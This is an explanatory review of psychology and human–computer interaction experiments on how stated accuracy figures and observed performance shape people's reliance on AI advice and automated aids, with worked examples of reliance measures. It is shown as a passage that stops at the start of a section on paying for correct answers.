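# Stated and observed accuracy: how each affects people's reliance on AI advice

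## What the experiments measure and what sensible reliance would look like

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems give advice, such as a diagnosis, a price or a forecast, and leave the decision to a person. How much people rely on this advice depends partly on how accurate they think the system is. They may have read a figure, such as "90% accurate", or formed their own impression by watching the system work. These two sources can conflict, and researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction have run experiments to measure how much each one affects reliance.

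In a typical trial, a participant answers a question, sees an AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), participants looked at a fictitious patient's symptoms and chose between common cold, influenza and dengue fever, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could revise their choice. Other studies set questions with only two possible answers. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), people predicted whether a speed dater would want to see his or her date again. Researchers record an answer before and after the advice so they can tell whether the advice changed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found this procedure in 20 of them.

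### Stated and observed accuracy

Stated accuracy is the share of correct answers that people are told the AI gave in an earlier test. The test normally uses held-out data, meaning cases that the developers kept out of the model's training. Observed accuracy is the share of correct answers the AI gives on the user's own cases.

People can learn an AI's observed accuracy from a summary score or from feedback on each case. Yin and colleagues gave no feedback on single predictions, but after 20 of them, one screen showed the participant's own score and the model's. Other experiments give feedback on every case, so users see each success and error as it happens and have to keep a rough count. A summary score is easier to take in, but it hides which cases the AI got wrong. Case-by-case feedback shows which ones they were, and single errors can then make an impression. Yin and colleagues cite factory-inspection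 experiments in which users received no stated accuracy figure and learned from feedback alone. In those experiments, the system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude about how far a person can depend on the AI, while reliance is the behaviour of using its advice in a decision. They often move together, but Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may rate a system highly mainly because it tends to agree with them. Researchers do not keep the two terms separate. Yin and colleagues use "trust" for both how often people's final answers matched the model's and a rating from one to ten, but only the rating measures trust as an attitude. Some studies ask about intentions instead. For example, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures "intended reliance", people's stated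 willingness to rely on a system in later tasks, which is closer to an attitude than to behaviour.

The experiments often use two measures of behaviour, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions, a person answering alone is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, their first answers would on average divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
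|---|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Person wrong at first | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With only two options, if the person and the AI are both wrong, they have chosen the same answer. They therefore agree on 56 questions (48 + 8) before the person sees any advice.

The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks on which a person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Suppose a person initially agrees with the AI on 56 of 100 tasks. If they never change an answer, their agreement fraction is 56% and their switch fraction is zero. If they switch to the AI's answer on 15 of the 44 tasks where they disagreed, the agreement fraction rises to 71% and the switch fraction to 34%.

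The more accurate the AI and the person are, the more often they agree before the person switches any answers. An AI that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time agree on 74% of questions even if the person never switches. This is why, in the first speed-dating experiment of Yin and colleagues, the group averages were higher for agreement (about 0.73 to 0.89) than for switching (about 0.2 to 0.6).

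The switch fraction is the better measure of the advice's effect, but it rests on fewer cases, only about nine out of 20 for the person in the example. It also requires people to answer before seeing the advice, so researchers can't calculate it directly when they show the advice from the start. For those studies, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes using a control group that saw no AI to estimate how many people would have disagreed with the advice, and then measuring how far the advised group moved.

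Experimenters compare averages like these between groups and report the size of the difference in one of two ways. Eta squared is the share of the variation between people that their group explains. In the first speed-dating experiment, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switch fractions before any feedback (eta squared 0.061). That number looks small mainly because individuals differ so much for other reasons. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain and a detailed display of AI advice about used-car prices, and found that people's accuracy differed by 5.1 percentage points, a d of 0.42.

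### When to follow the advice

To judge whether people rely on an AI too much or too little, one needs to know what a sensible person would do. On a two-option question the answer follows from a short calculation. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right and *h* the probability that the person is. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. With independent errors, the AI alone is right with probability *a*(1 − *h*) and the person alone with probability *h*(1 − *a*). The chance that the AI is the one who is right in a disagreement is therefore

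*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

With *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.6, this is 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73. It is lower than 0.8 because when a person who does better than chance disagrees with the AI, that is some evidence against the AI. It is still well above one half, so the person should switch to the AI's answer.

Suppose a person switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of their disagreements, without knowing which of them are the AI's errors. If the person's accuracy is *h* and the AI's is *a*, the expected accuracy of the final answers is *h* + *s*(*a* − *h*). This is a straight line in *s*, so the best policy is to switch in every disagreement if the AI is more accurate than the person, and in none if it is less accurate. In the example, never switching gives the person 60% accuracy, switching half the time gives 70%, and always switching gives 80%.

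The rule holds whether or not the person's and the AI's errors are independent, but the 0.73 figure assumes that they are. In practice, people and AI systems tend to get the same hard cases wrong. If that raised the number of questions both get right from 48 to 56 in 100, they would disagree on only 28, and the AI would be right on 24 of those, or 86%. Always switching to the AI's answer would still gain 20 correct answers per 100 questions, because the gain equals the difference between *a* and *h*.

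Following an 80% accurate AI 80% of the time is a poor standard for reliance, though some papers use it and call reliance excessive when people accept advice more often than the AI is right. To reach 80% agreement, the person in the example would have to switch to the AI's answer on 24 of the 44 disagreements, and would get 71% correct. Switching on 80% of the disagreements would give 76%, still below the 80% that comes from always following the AI. Matching the rate would be ideal only if the person rejected the advice in exactly the cases where the AI is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people who follow a 66.7% accurate AI on 66.7% of cases could score anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

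In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, 240 participants each judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. They rejected the advice on 30.5% of trials, close to the AI's error rate of 25%, but about two thirds of the advice they rejected was right. Their average accuracy was between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on the display, when accepting all the advice would have given 75%. The most detailed display raised accuracy by making people follow the advice more. Compared with the plainest display, they accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the same general point that people who follow advice more "blindly" can become more accurate without getting better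 at telling good advice from bad.

To apply the rule, a person needs to know both the model's accuracy and their own. A stated accuracy supplies only the first, and most people have never measured the second. Yin and colleagues recommend that people try a task by themselves before they use a model, so that they can find out how accurate they are. In their first experiment, only 68 of 1,994 participants (3.4%) were at least as accurate as the model over the first 20 predictions.

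Always switching to the AI's answer stops being the best policy once the person knows something about the particular case. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever their own chance of being right is below some cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the worker relies more on the AI, and accuracy rises until the cutoff equals the AI's own accuracy in such disagreements, then falls. In the running example, suppose the person feels sure of their first answer in 14 of the 44 disagreements and is right in 10 of those. Keeping these 14 answers and switching on the other 30 gives 86 correct answers in 100, six more than always following the AI. A single accuracy percentage is the same for every case, so it cannot identify those 14.

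### How little 20 cases reveal

Observed accuracy is weak evidence over a short run, even though it feels firmer than a figure in the instructions because the user saw the results. If an AI gets 16 of 20 cases right, its observed accuracy is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation, puts its true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. An AI that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 in about 13% of runs, and one that is right only 65% of the time will get 16 or more in about 12%. If the true accuracy were 58%, the AI would be slightly less accurate than the person in the running example, who would then do better to ignore it.

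Narrowing this down takes many more cases. With 320 right out of 400, the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Developers usually have test sets of about that size. In the first speed-dating experiment, the stated accuracy figures came from held-out data on 500 participants. Someone who believed that such a test set and their own 20 cases came from the same source should therefore give the test set much more weight. If the model got 450 of 500 right in the test and then 16 of 20 in use, the pooled estimate is 466 out of 520, or 89.6%, so the new cases should lower the estimate from 90% by less than half a percentage point.

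This holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones. When they do not (distribution shift), the 500 test cases may have little bearing on the user's situation, and the 20 observed ones may be the best evidence available. A user who gives a lot of weight to a short run could therefore be making a statistical mistake or be sensibly suspicious of the test, and an observer could not tell which from the behaviour alone. Yin and colleagues think it is probably desirable for people to attend to their own experience where test data and real use differ, but they warn that people may lose faith in an accurate model after a few unlucky predictions.

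### Measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance usually means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the AI is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers measure these concepts in three different ways.

Ten of the 22 studies in their review take what they call the traditional view, which considers only the final answer. A person who ends up with the AI's wrong answer counts as having over-relied, even if it was their own answer from the start. Another ten studies count only the cases in which the advice could have made a difference, using two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person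 who was right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. The remaining two studies assess whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful by classifying every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including those where the person and the AI agreed at first.

The choice of measure matters a good deal. Suppose that, for the person who switched on 15 of the 44 disagreements, the AI was right on 11 of those 15 and wrong on four. The final answers are then 67% correct, and the measures are as follows.

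| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 71 of 100 tasks | 71% |
| Switch fraction | 15 of 44 disagreements | 34% |
| Relative AI reliance | 11 of 32 chances to correct an error | 34% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 12 right answers kept | 67% |
| Over-reliance, final answers only | 12 of the AI's 20 errors | 60% |
| Over-reliance, share of wrong advice adopted in disagreements | 4 of 12 | 33% |
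| Over-reliance, share of all disagreements | 4 of 44 | 9% |

All three versions of over-reliance are in use. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the definition that gives 33%, and the appendix of Raees and Papangelis lists the formula that gives 9%. Comparing over-reliance rates across papers requires checking their denominators.

The paired ratios can show patterns that an overall accuracy figure hides. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 participants work with two diagnostic systems, and chose the cases so that each system was right on exactly half of them. Average relative AI reliance was 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58 with the system whose training data contained the three diseases in equal numbers. The averages were 0.12 and 0.75 with the other system, which leaned towards dengue. Participants had largely stopped taking that system's advice, even when it was right.

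Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition is flawed because it judges decisions by hindsight. A person who follows advice that has a 73% chance of being right has decided well, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The definition also leads to contradictions. In several studies, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too rarely, but the researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

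Their alternative starts from the score a rational decision-maker could expect. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and they compare people with two reference points. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher, and is 80% in the running example. The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by using all the information in each case. If the feeling of being sure is the only such information in the example, the benchmark is 86%.

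The person who scored 67% falls 19 points short of the 86% benchmark. Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall in two by calculating how well a rational decision-maker would do with the same number of switches. If all 15 switches came from the 30 disagreements in which the person felt unsure, the expected score would be 73%. The 13 points between 73 and 86 are reliance loss, which comes from switching too seldom, and the six points between 67 and 73 are discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong questions. The published framework divides both losses by the distance between baseline and benchmark so that different experiments can share a scale. A believable statement that the AI is 80% accurate might persuade this person to switch every time, which would raise the score only to the baseline of 80%.

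When every case is different, as with texts or personal profiles, the benchmark is hard to estimate, and Guo and colleagues can only put bounds on it. The framework also assumes a choice between two given answers, so it does not fit tasks in which people choose a number between their own estimate and the AI's. Still, the framework changes how published results are read. In an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

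Another reanalysis tests the effect of the three-step trial itself, using an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw the advice together with the question. Those who answered first came closer to the ideal level of reliance, but were slightly worse at picking the cases on which to follow the AI. Participants answer first in most of the experiments, so the results may somewhat overstate how sensibly people rely on AI in everyday use, where the advice is often visible from the start.

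## Automated aids: operators told the wrong reliability

In the older experiments on automation, people seldom gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, focused mostly on collision warnings, threat detectors and other aids that monitor for a problem while the operator does something else. The operator can go along with the aid or stop and check. These researchers call an aid's accuracy its reliability. They call acting on an alert "compliance" and carrying on when there is no alert "reliance", in a narrow sense. Both count as reliance in the broader sense of using the aid's advice.

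### A false percentage

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers of the Georgia Institute of Technology gave three groups an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told one group that it was 60% reliable, another 75% and the third 90%. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another. At the start, participants' expectations matched the figure they had been told.

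After the first day, people who had been told the aid was 90% reliable gave estimates that did not differ statistically from the true 75%. Those who had been told 60% kept underestimating its reliability until the end of each experiment, even when they had four days to watch it do better.

Part of the reason may be that errors are easier to notice than their absence. If an aid errs one time in four, someone who expected one error in ten will soon notice the extra errors, but someone who expected four in ten has to notice that errors are missing. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that an aid's failures change trust more than its successes do. Another possible reason is that people often underestimate imperfect automation, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* points out. That tendency would lower high estimates towards the true reliability and keep low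 ones below it.

The stated figures made little difference to how much people used the aid. Use generally stayed the same or rose with experience, whichever figure they had heard. People told the aid was 60% reliable thought less of it for days but used it about as much as everyone else.

This could be sensible. If people should follow an aid whenever it is more accurate than they are, then someone who could catch only half of the problems while busy with another task should use a 60% reliable aid as readily as a 90% reliable one. The experiments do not show that participants reasoned this way, but the possibility that they did is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to AI advice. A person with one question and time to think may well be right more than 60% of the time, so a false reliability figure could change whether that person thinks the advice is worth following.

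### Descriptions without a percentage

An earlier Georgia Tech project did find a short-lived effect on use. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, changed people's expectations with a written description of the aid and its maker. The unfavourable version described an untested prototype that would probably make some errors, and the favourable one described a proven, error-free product from an established company. When 53 students read descriptions of this kind, those given the favourable one expected the system to perform correctly 95% of the time on average, compared with 72% for those given the unfavourable one. Before reading, both groups had expected automated systems in general to perform correctly about 90% of the time.

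In the main experiment, 60 younger and 60 older adults ran a simulated warehouse. They matched barcodes on incoming packages while an aid told them when a truck was full. They could check the truck themselves, but this hid the barcode task. The aid was right about 90% of the trucks in three blocks of about 20 minutes each, and about 60% in a fourth.

In the first block, younger adults who had read the favourable description depended on the aid for 58% of trucks, compared with 40.5% for those who had read the unfavourable one. The gap among older adults was under five percentage points and not statistically significant. By the second block, the descriptions no longer had a significant effect in either age group, and Mayer and colleagues conclude that such effects fade within 20 to 30 minutes. The evidence for fading is limited because only 20 people in each age group read each description.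 In the second block, younger adults complied with 62% of alerts if they had read the favourable description and 47% if they had read the unfavourable one. With groups this small, that gap could be due to chance, or it could be what remained of the effect.

The type of error the aid made had a clearer influence. Half of the participants experienced only false alarms, and the other half experienced only misses (full trucks the aid failed to report). The overall reliability was the same, so the description "90% reliable" did not indicate which type of error to expect. By the third block, younger adults who had experienced false alarms complied with 35% of alerts, compared with 71.5% for those who had experienced misses.

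A third group read that the aid was very reliable but could make errors, along with an explanation of false alarms and misses. Their expectations of its reliability were about the same as those of the group given the favourable description, but the younger members depended on it for only 35% of trucks in the first block. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the explanation helped people recognise errors. If so, a warning about the kinds of error can reduce reliance without changing how reliable people expect the aid to be.

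### Learning from one case at a time

Other researchers let people work out the reliability for themselves. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, studied a task in which people classify ships with the help of automation whose reliability changes. In the group's first experiment with this task, participants classified 120 ships. The automation was right on 36 of the first 40 (90%) for some participants and on 24 (60%) for others, then on 60 of the remaining 80 (75%) for everyone. Participants were not told how reliable the automation was or warned that its reliability would change.

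As in most of the AI advice studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. After every ship, they learned the right answer and used a slider to estimate how likely the automation was to be right next time. The estimates started too low and rose towards the true value without reaching it, and they dipped just after an error. The slider may have kept the estimates low, because it returned to 50% before each rating.

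A simple learning rule explains much of this pattern. After each case, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 75%, a correct answer raises the estimate to 77.5%, and an error lowers it to 67.5%. The error has three times the effect of the success, even though the learning rate is the same for both, because the person mostly expected a success. A stronger reaction to failures therefore does not by itself prove bias.

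A version of the rule with two learning rates best explained the ratings of 240 participants overall, across this experiment and two later ones in which reliability changed more sharply. In that version, people normally use a slowly changing estimate but switch to a faster one when the two estimates differ widely, as they would after a sudden change. Participants varied a great deal, and some in every condition hardly updated their estimates.

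A summary score becomes more stable as cases accumulate, unlike an estimate updated by the learning rule. If the automation has been right on 30 of 40 ships and then makes an error, its score drops from 75% to 73%, and later errors move it even less. Under the learning rule with a rate of 0.1, the newest case always counts for a tenth of the estimate, and the last 20 cases carry 88% of the weight. Even after long experience, the estimate varies about as much as an average of 19 cases would, because the person keeps forgetting most of the earlier cases.

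Forgetting older cases helps people judge a system whose reliability changes. In the first ship experiment, the automation was equally reliable for both groups over the last 80 ships. At the end, a total score would still have been 80% for the group that began with 90% reliability and 70% for the other group, whereas the learning rule would have brought both estimates to around 75%. Of the participants whose ratings clearly favoured one model, no more than 9% in any condition weighted all cases equally, as a total score does.

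A score can also correct an overly harsh impression. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people searched 200 slides for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an aid. The half who then learned how many errors the aid had made in total rated it more favourably than those who had only their own impressions.

The learning rule does not explain the result of Barg-Walkow and Rogers. At a rate of 0.1, the 15-point gap between a stated 60% and a true 75% would shrink to about a quarter of a point within 40 cases, but their participants still underestimated the aid after days of use. A plausible reason is that the ship task showed people the right answer and asked for a new estimate every time, whereas a second task leaves people less attention for tracking how often the aid is right. Mayer and colleagues offer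 a similar explanation for why descriptions affected their busy participants. They contrast their result with an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in which people searched X-rays of luggage for weapons and had no other task. There, calling a 90% reliable aid an "expert" or a "novice" did not change how much people used it. With a 70% reliable aid, people relied more on the "expert" at first, then less as they saw its errors.

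Trust may follow reliability less closely than these estimates do. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people used an aid whose reliability changed and received immediate feedback on their performance. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust declined in both groups and did not follow the changes.

### Expecting the aid to fail

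A low expectation of reliability can be useful if it keeps people alert. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Chappell (1997) in which some participants spent a day with a fault-free version of a system before everyone used a 90% reliable one. These experienced users were less likely to notice the first failures than people new to the system. The extra practice should have helped them, so they probably missed the failures because they had stopped expecting them. But their expectation came from what they had seen, and a printed "100% reliable" might have affected them less.

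A study of pilots by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002), which Mayer and colleagues also describe, comes closer to testing the effect of a statement about reliability. Pilots whom the researchers had told that a system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after its errors than pilots who had not been told. An honest statement may therefore keep people from overreacting to a good system's first mistakes.

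Telling people how often an aid catches faults does not always help. Du and colleagues describe work by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), who told participants that an aid caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults. Neither trust nor performance seemed better than in an earlier study that didn't give participants this information, though other differences between the two studies could have hidden a benefit.

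### Which percentage to state

Du and colleagues suspected that results of this sort depend on which percentage people are told. A detector's reliability can be stated in at least three ways. Overall accuracy is the share of all its responses that are right. Predictive values are the share of alerts that are right and the share of silences that are right. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases in which the detector stays silent.

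The percentage of threats an aid detects and the percentage of its alarms that are real can differ greatly when threats are rare. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that catches 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags, when one bag in 100 contains a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, the scanner sounds for 95 of the 100 that contain threats and 495 of the 9,900 that are harmless. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real, though the scanner is "95% accurate" overall. To work out the 16% from the hit rate, an operator has to know how common threats are and combine the numbers correctly, which people find hard.

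In the experiment, participants kept a drifting circle on target with a joystick while a detector searched drone photographs for a person. They could switch to the photographs to check, but could not see the circle while doing so. Each of the 60 people in the analysis did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and three in ten trials contained a threat. Participants heard one kind of percentage, practised calculating it, and could see it on the screen throughout. After every trial, they learned whether their response was right.

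The table gives results for the less reliable detector first and the more reliable one second.

| Information given | Stated figures | Silences left unchecked | Average score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.6; 12.2 |
| Predictive values | Alerts 54%, silences 92%; alerts 78%, silences 97% | 84%; 91% | 11.0; 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | Hits 87%, rejections 69%; hits 93%, rejections 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.9; 11.4 |

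People who saw the hit and correct rejection rates checked the photographs most often when there was no alert, and they scored lowest. People who saw predictive values checked least, but scored about the same as those who saw overall accuracy. The kind of information had no significant effect on trust or on how often people acted on alerts without checking.

In this study, the stated reliability continued to affect behaviour even though participants saw the outcome of every trial. The less reliable detector missed only two threats in 50 trials and the more reliable one missed one, so participants had little chance to learn from experience how often the detector was right when it gave no alarm. The stated figure, 92% or 97%, gave them this information directly.

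Du and colleagues call the high reliance under predictive values appropriate because it came close to the stated percentages. For instance, participants left 84% of silences unchecked when 92% were right. Matching the percentage is a poor standard here too. The less reliable detector missed a threat in two of its 26 silences, and finding one earned at most five points, so checking a silence gained less than 0.4 points on average. If checking lowered the tracking score by more than that, the best policy was never to check. Every group was given a figure, so the experiment cannot show that stating overall accuracy or predictive values was better than stating nothing.

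The difference in scores came from the tracking task, since all three groups detected threats about equally well. A useful percentage saved people from unnecessary checking and left them more time for tracking. Someone who asks an AI a single question may have no other work to return to. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, where people had no separate task, information about the automation's confidence didn't improve how accurately they used it or how quickly they decided. The paper suggests that people may depend more on such information when a second task leaves them less time to verify the advice.

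## Speed dating: telling people a model is 60% to 95% accurate

In the first of their three speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues attached different but true accuracy figures to identical advice, and gave one group no figure. The 1,994 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. This design allowed a comparison between a true figure and none, which was not possible in the other two studies because Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people false reliability figures and Du and colleagues gave every group a figure.

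### The task

The dates were real ones from speed-dating evenings that Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues ran for graduate students at Columbia University between 2002 and 2004, described in *Gender Differences in Mate Selection* (2006). After each four-minute conversation, both people recorded whether they wanted to meet again and rated each other on six qualities, such as attractiveness and ambition.

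Participants judged 40 of these meetings. For each one, they saw some facts about the speed dater and the date, what the dater valued in a partner, and the scores out of ten the dater gave the date. They predicted whether the dater would want to meet again, then saw the model's prediction and predicted again. One of the scores was how much the dater had liked the date, so the task was easier than it sounds.

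In the data that Fisman and colleagues analysed, people wanted to meet 43% of their partners again, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 57% of the time. A model that is 60% accurate is only slightly better than always predicting "no", though participants had no reason to know this.

Yin and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups. Four groups read that the researchers had tested the model on a large set of speed daters, and that its predictions were correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of them. They saw the figure again each time the model made a prediction. The fifth group read nothing about accuracy. Within each group, about half of the people earned a flat $1.50, and the rest earned another 10 cents for every correct final prediction. This made ten subgroups of about 200 people each.

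### Four true figures for the same advice

The researchers built four models, ranging from a simple set of rules to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On held-out data from 500 speed daters, the models were about 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accurate, so each figure in the instructions was a model's actual test result.

Models with very different accuracies make many of the same predictions. Out of 500 cases, a 60% accurate model gets 300 right and a 95% accurate one gets 475 right, so they must both be right on at least 275 of the same cases. All four models must be right together on at least 75. They can share at most 25 errors, because the best model makes only 25, but models tend to get the same hard cases wrong. The experiment used 40 meetings for which all four models made the same prediction, which was right for 32 meetings and wrong for eight.

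This selection made the figures poor forecasts for these 40 meetings, although they were true of the test. If the 40 meetings had been drawn at random, a 95% accurate model would have made eight or more errors only about once in 1,400 attempts, and a 60% accurate model would have got 32 or more right about once in 165. Anyone who took the figure as a forecast was misled, even though everything they had read was true.

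Everyone in the speed-dating experiment got the same advice and was randomly assigned a stated accuracy, so any consistent difference between the groups had to come from the stated figure. When models differ in actual accuracy, people might follow the more accurate one more just because its advice is better. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people judged whether faces were synthetic with help from a model that was 60% or 90% accurate, and some were told a false figure. People agreed with the 60% model more when told it was 90% accurate, and with the 90% model less when told it was 60% accurate. But they still agreed more with the better model when they thought it was only 60% accurate, perhaps partly because a more accurate model agrees with people more often anyway.

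### The first 20 predictions

During the first half, nobody learned whether any prediction was right. People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who had read 60%, 70% or no accuracy figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports average agreement of about 80% for the two higher figures and about 75% for the rest, a difference of about one prediction in 20.

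They also put the switch fraction at about 30% for people who had read a lower accuracy figure or none. With 75% final agreement, this implies that people initially disagreed with the model on about seven of the 20 meetings and changed their answer on about two. A high stated accuracy added roughly one more switch, which would bring the switch fraction to about 44%.

The stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation between people in agreement and 6.1% in switching (measured by eta squared). Differences this large are very unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of this size, but knowing which figure someone had read would be little help in predicting how often they followed the model. Part of the variation is noise, because one changed answer moves a switch fraction based on seven disagreements by 14 points.

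By a common rule of thumb, an eta squared of 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large, though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends these benchmarks only as a last resort. Comparing two people may be more informative. If the five accuracy levels are merged into a high group (90% and 95%) and a low group (none, 60% and 70%), Cohen's d for switching is about 0.5. This means that a randomly chosen person from the high group would switch more often than one from the low group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the stated accuracy made no difference.

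The division into a high pair and a low set is based on the data. Yin and colleagues compared all ten groups with one another, using a test that allows for the large number of comparisons. Of the 48 comparisons between the high pair and the low set across the two measures, 37 were statistically significant. Only two comparisons within the high pair or the low set were significant. One of them was in switching, between the 60% and 70% groups on flat pay, so the low set was not perfectly uniform.

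This looks like a threshold between 70% and 90%, but no group was told the model was 80% accurate, and the experiment cannot distinguish a jump from a steady rise. A jump could be reasonable, since someone who expects to get 75% right alone should follow a model that is 90% or 95% accurate and ignore one that is 60% or 70% accurate. But that person should always switch or never switch, and the average switching rates were far from both. Those averages could come from a mixture of people who nearly always switched and people who almost never did, or from many people who switched occasionally.

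People given no accuracy figure behaved much like those told the model was 60% or 70% accurate, so stating a mediocre accuracy did not detectably reduce reliance.

### A score at the halfway point

After the first 20 predictions, a feedback screen always reported the model's accuracy as 80%, next to the participant's own score. Participants got no feedback on individual predictions, so they had to take this figure on trust, like the one in the instructions. The second half therefore compares two reported numbers, one from a test on other people's dates and one from the 20 dates the participant had just judged. It provides little evidence about how people react to watching a model succeed and fail.

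Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did give feedback on single cases. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot did no worse than the consistently right one (48% against 38%). No participants received a summary score, so the study cannot show whether one score works as well as feedback on every case. It does suggest that the speed-dating participants learned little about the model's accuracy from seeing its predictions alone in the first half, which makes that half a fairly clean test of how the stated accuracy affected them.

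After seeing the screen, all ten groups agreed with the model more than before, including the people who had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate and had just seen it score lower. The screen also showed most participants that the model had scored higher than they had. Yin and colleagues think this comparison explains the rise in agreement better than the gap between the model's stated and observed accuracy does.

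### The last 20 predictions

The stated accuracy still made a difference in the second half, but a smaller one. The table gives eta squared for each measure.

| Measure | Before the feedback screen | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Trust rating | 0.049 | 0.008 |

All six effects are statistically significant. The trust ratings deserve less weight than the other two measures because people gave both ratings at the end of the experiment. They had to recall how much they had trusted the model before the feedback, and by then they already knew its score.

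Eta squared makes the drop look steeper than it was, because it grows with the square of the differences between groups. If individuals varied about as much in both halves, the fall from 0.036 to 0.007 means that the differences in agreement shrank to about 44% of their earlier size, and the differences in switching to 48%. The remaining effect was a little under half a prediction in 20.

An effect this small is hard to detect by comparing groups of 200 people two at a time. No two groups differed significantly in agreement, and only five pairs did in switching. In four of those five pairs, one group had read 60% and the other had read 90% or 95%. The 70% groups no longer differed detectably from the 90% and 95% groups. The overall test could still detect the effect because it uses all 1,994 people.

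He and colleagues later wrote that observed accuracy "canceled out" the effect of stated accuracy in this study. That is wrong for this experiment, where the effect shrank but remained significant. They may have been thinking of the pairwise comparisons, or of the second experiment, where the stated figure had no detectable effect once people had seen the model score only 55%. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) better describes the effect as having "decreased", but links the decrease to users finding the model less accurate than stated. In this experiment, the model's score of 80% was below the stated figure for some groups and above it for others.

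The gap seems to have closed mainly because people who started out sceptical began switching more often, while the others did not lose much faith in the model. Switching rose significantly in all six groups that had read an accuracy of 60% or 70%, or no figure, but in only one of the four that had read 90% or 95%.

The feedback screen was probably the main reason the effect faded, but every participant saw it, so the experiment cannot show how much the effect would have faded without it. Mayer and colleagues found that the effect of a written description wore off within half an hour as people used an aid. Participants in the speed-dating experiment probably didn't forget the stated figure, because it appeared with every prediction, but they may have stopped paying attention to it.

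### Paying for correct answers

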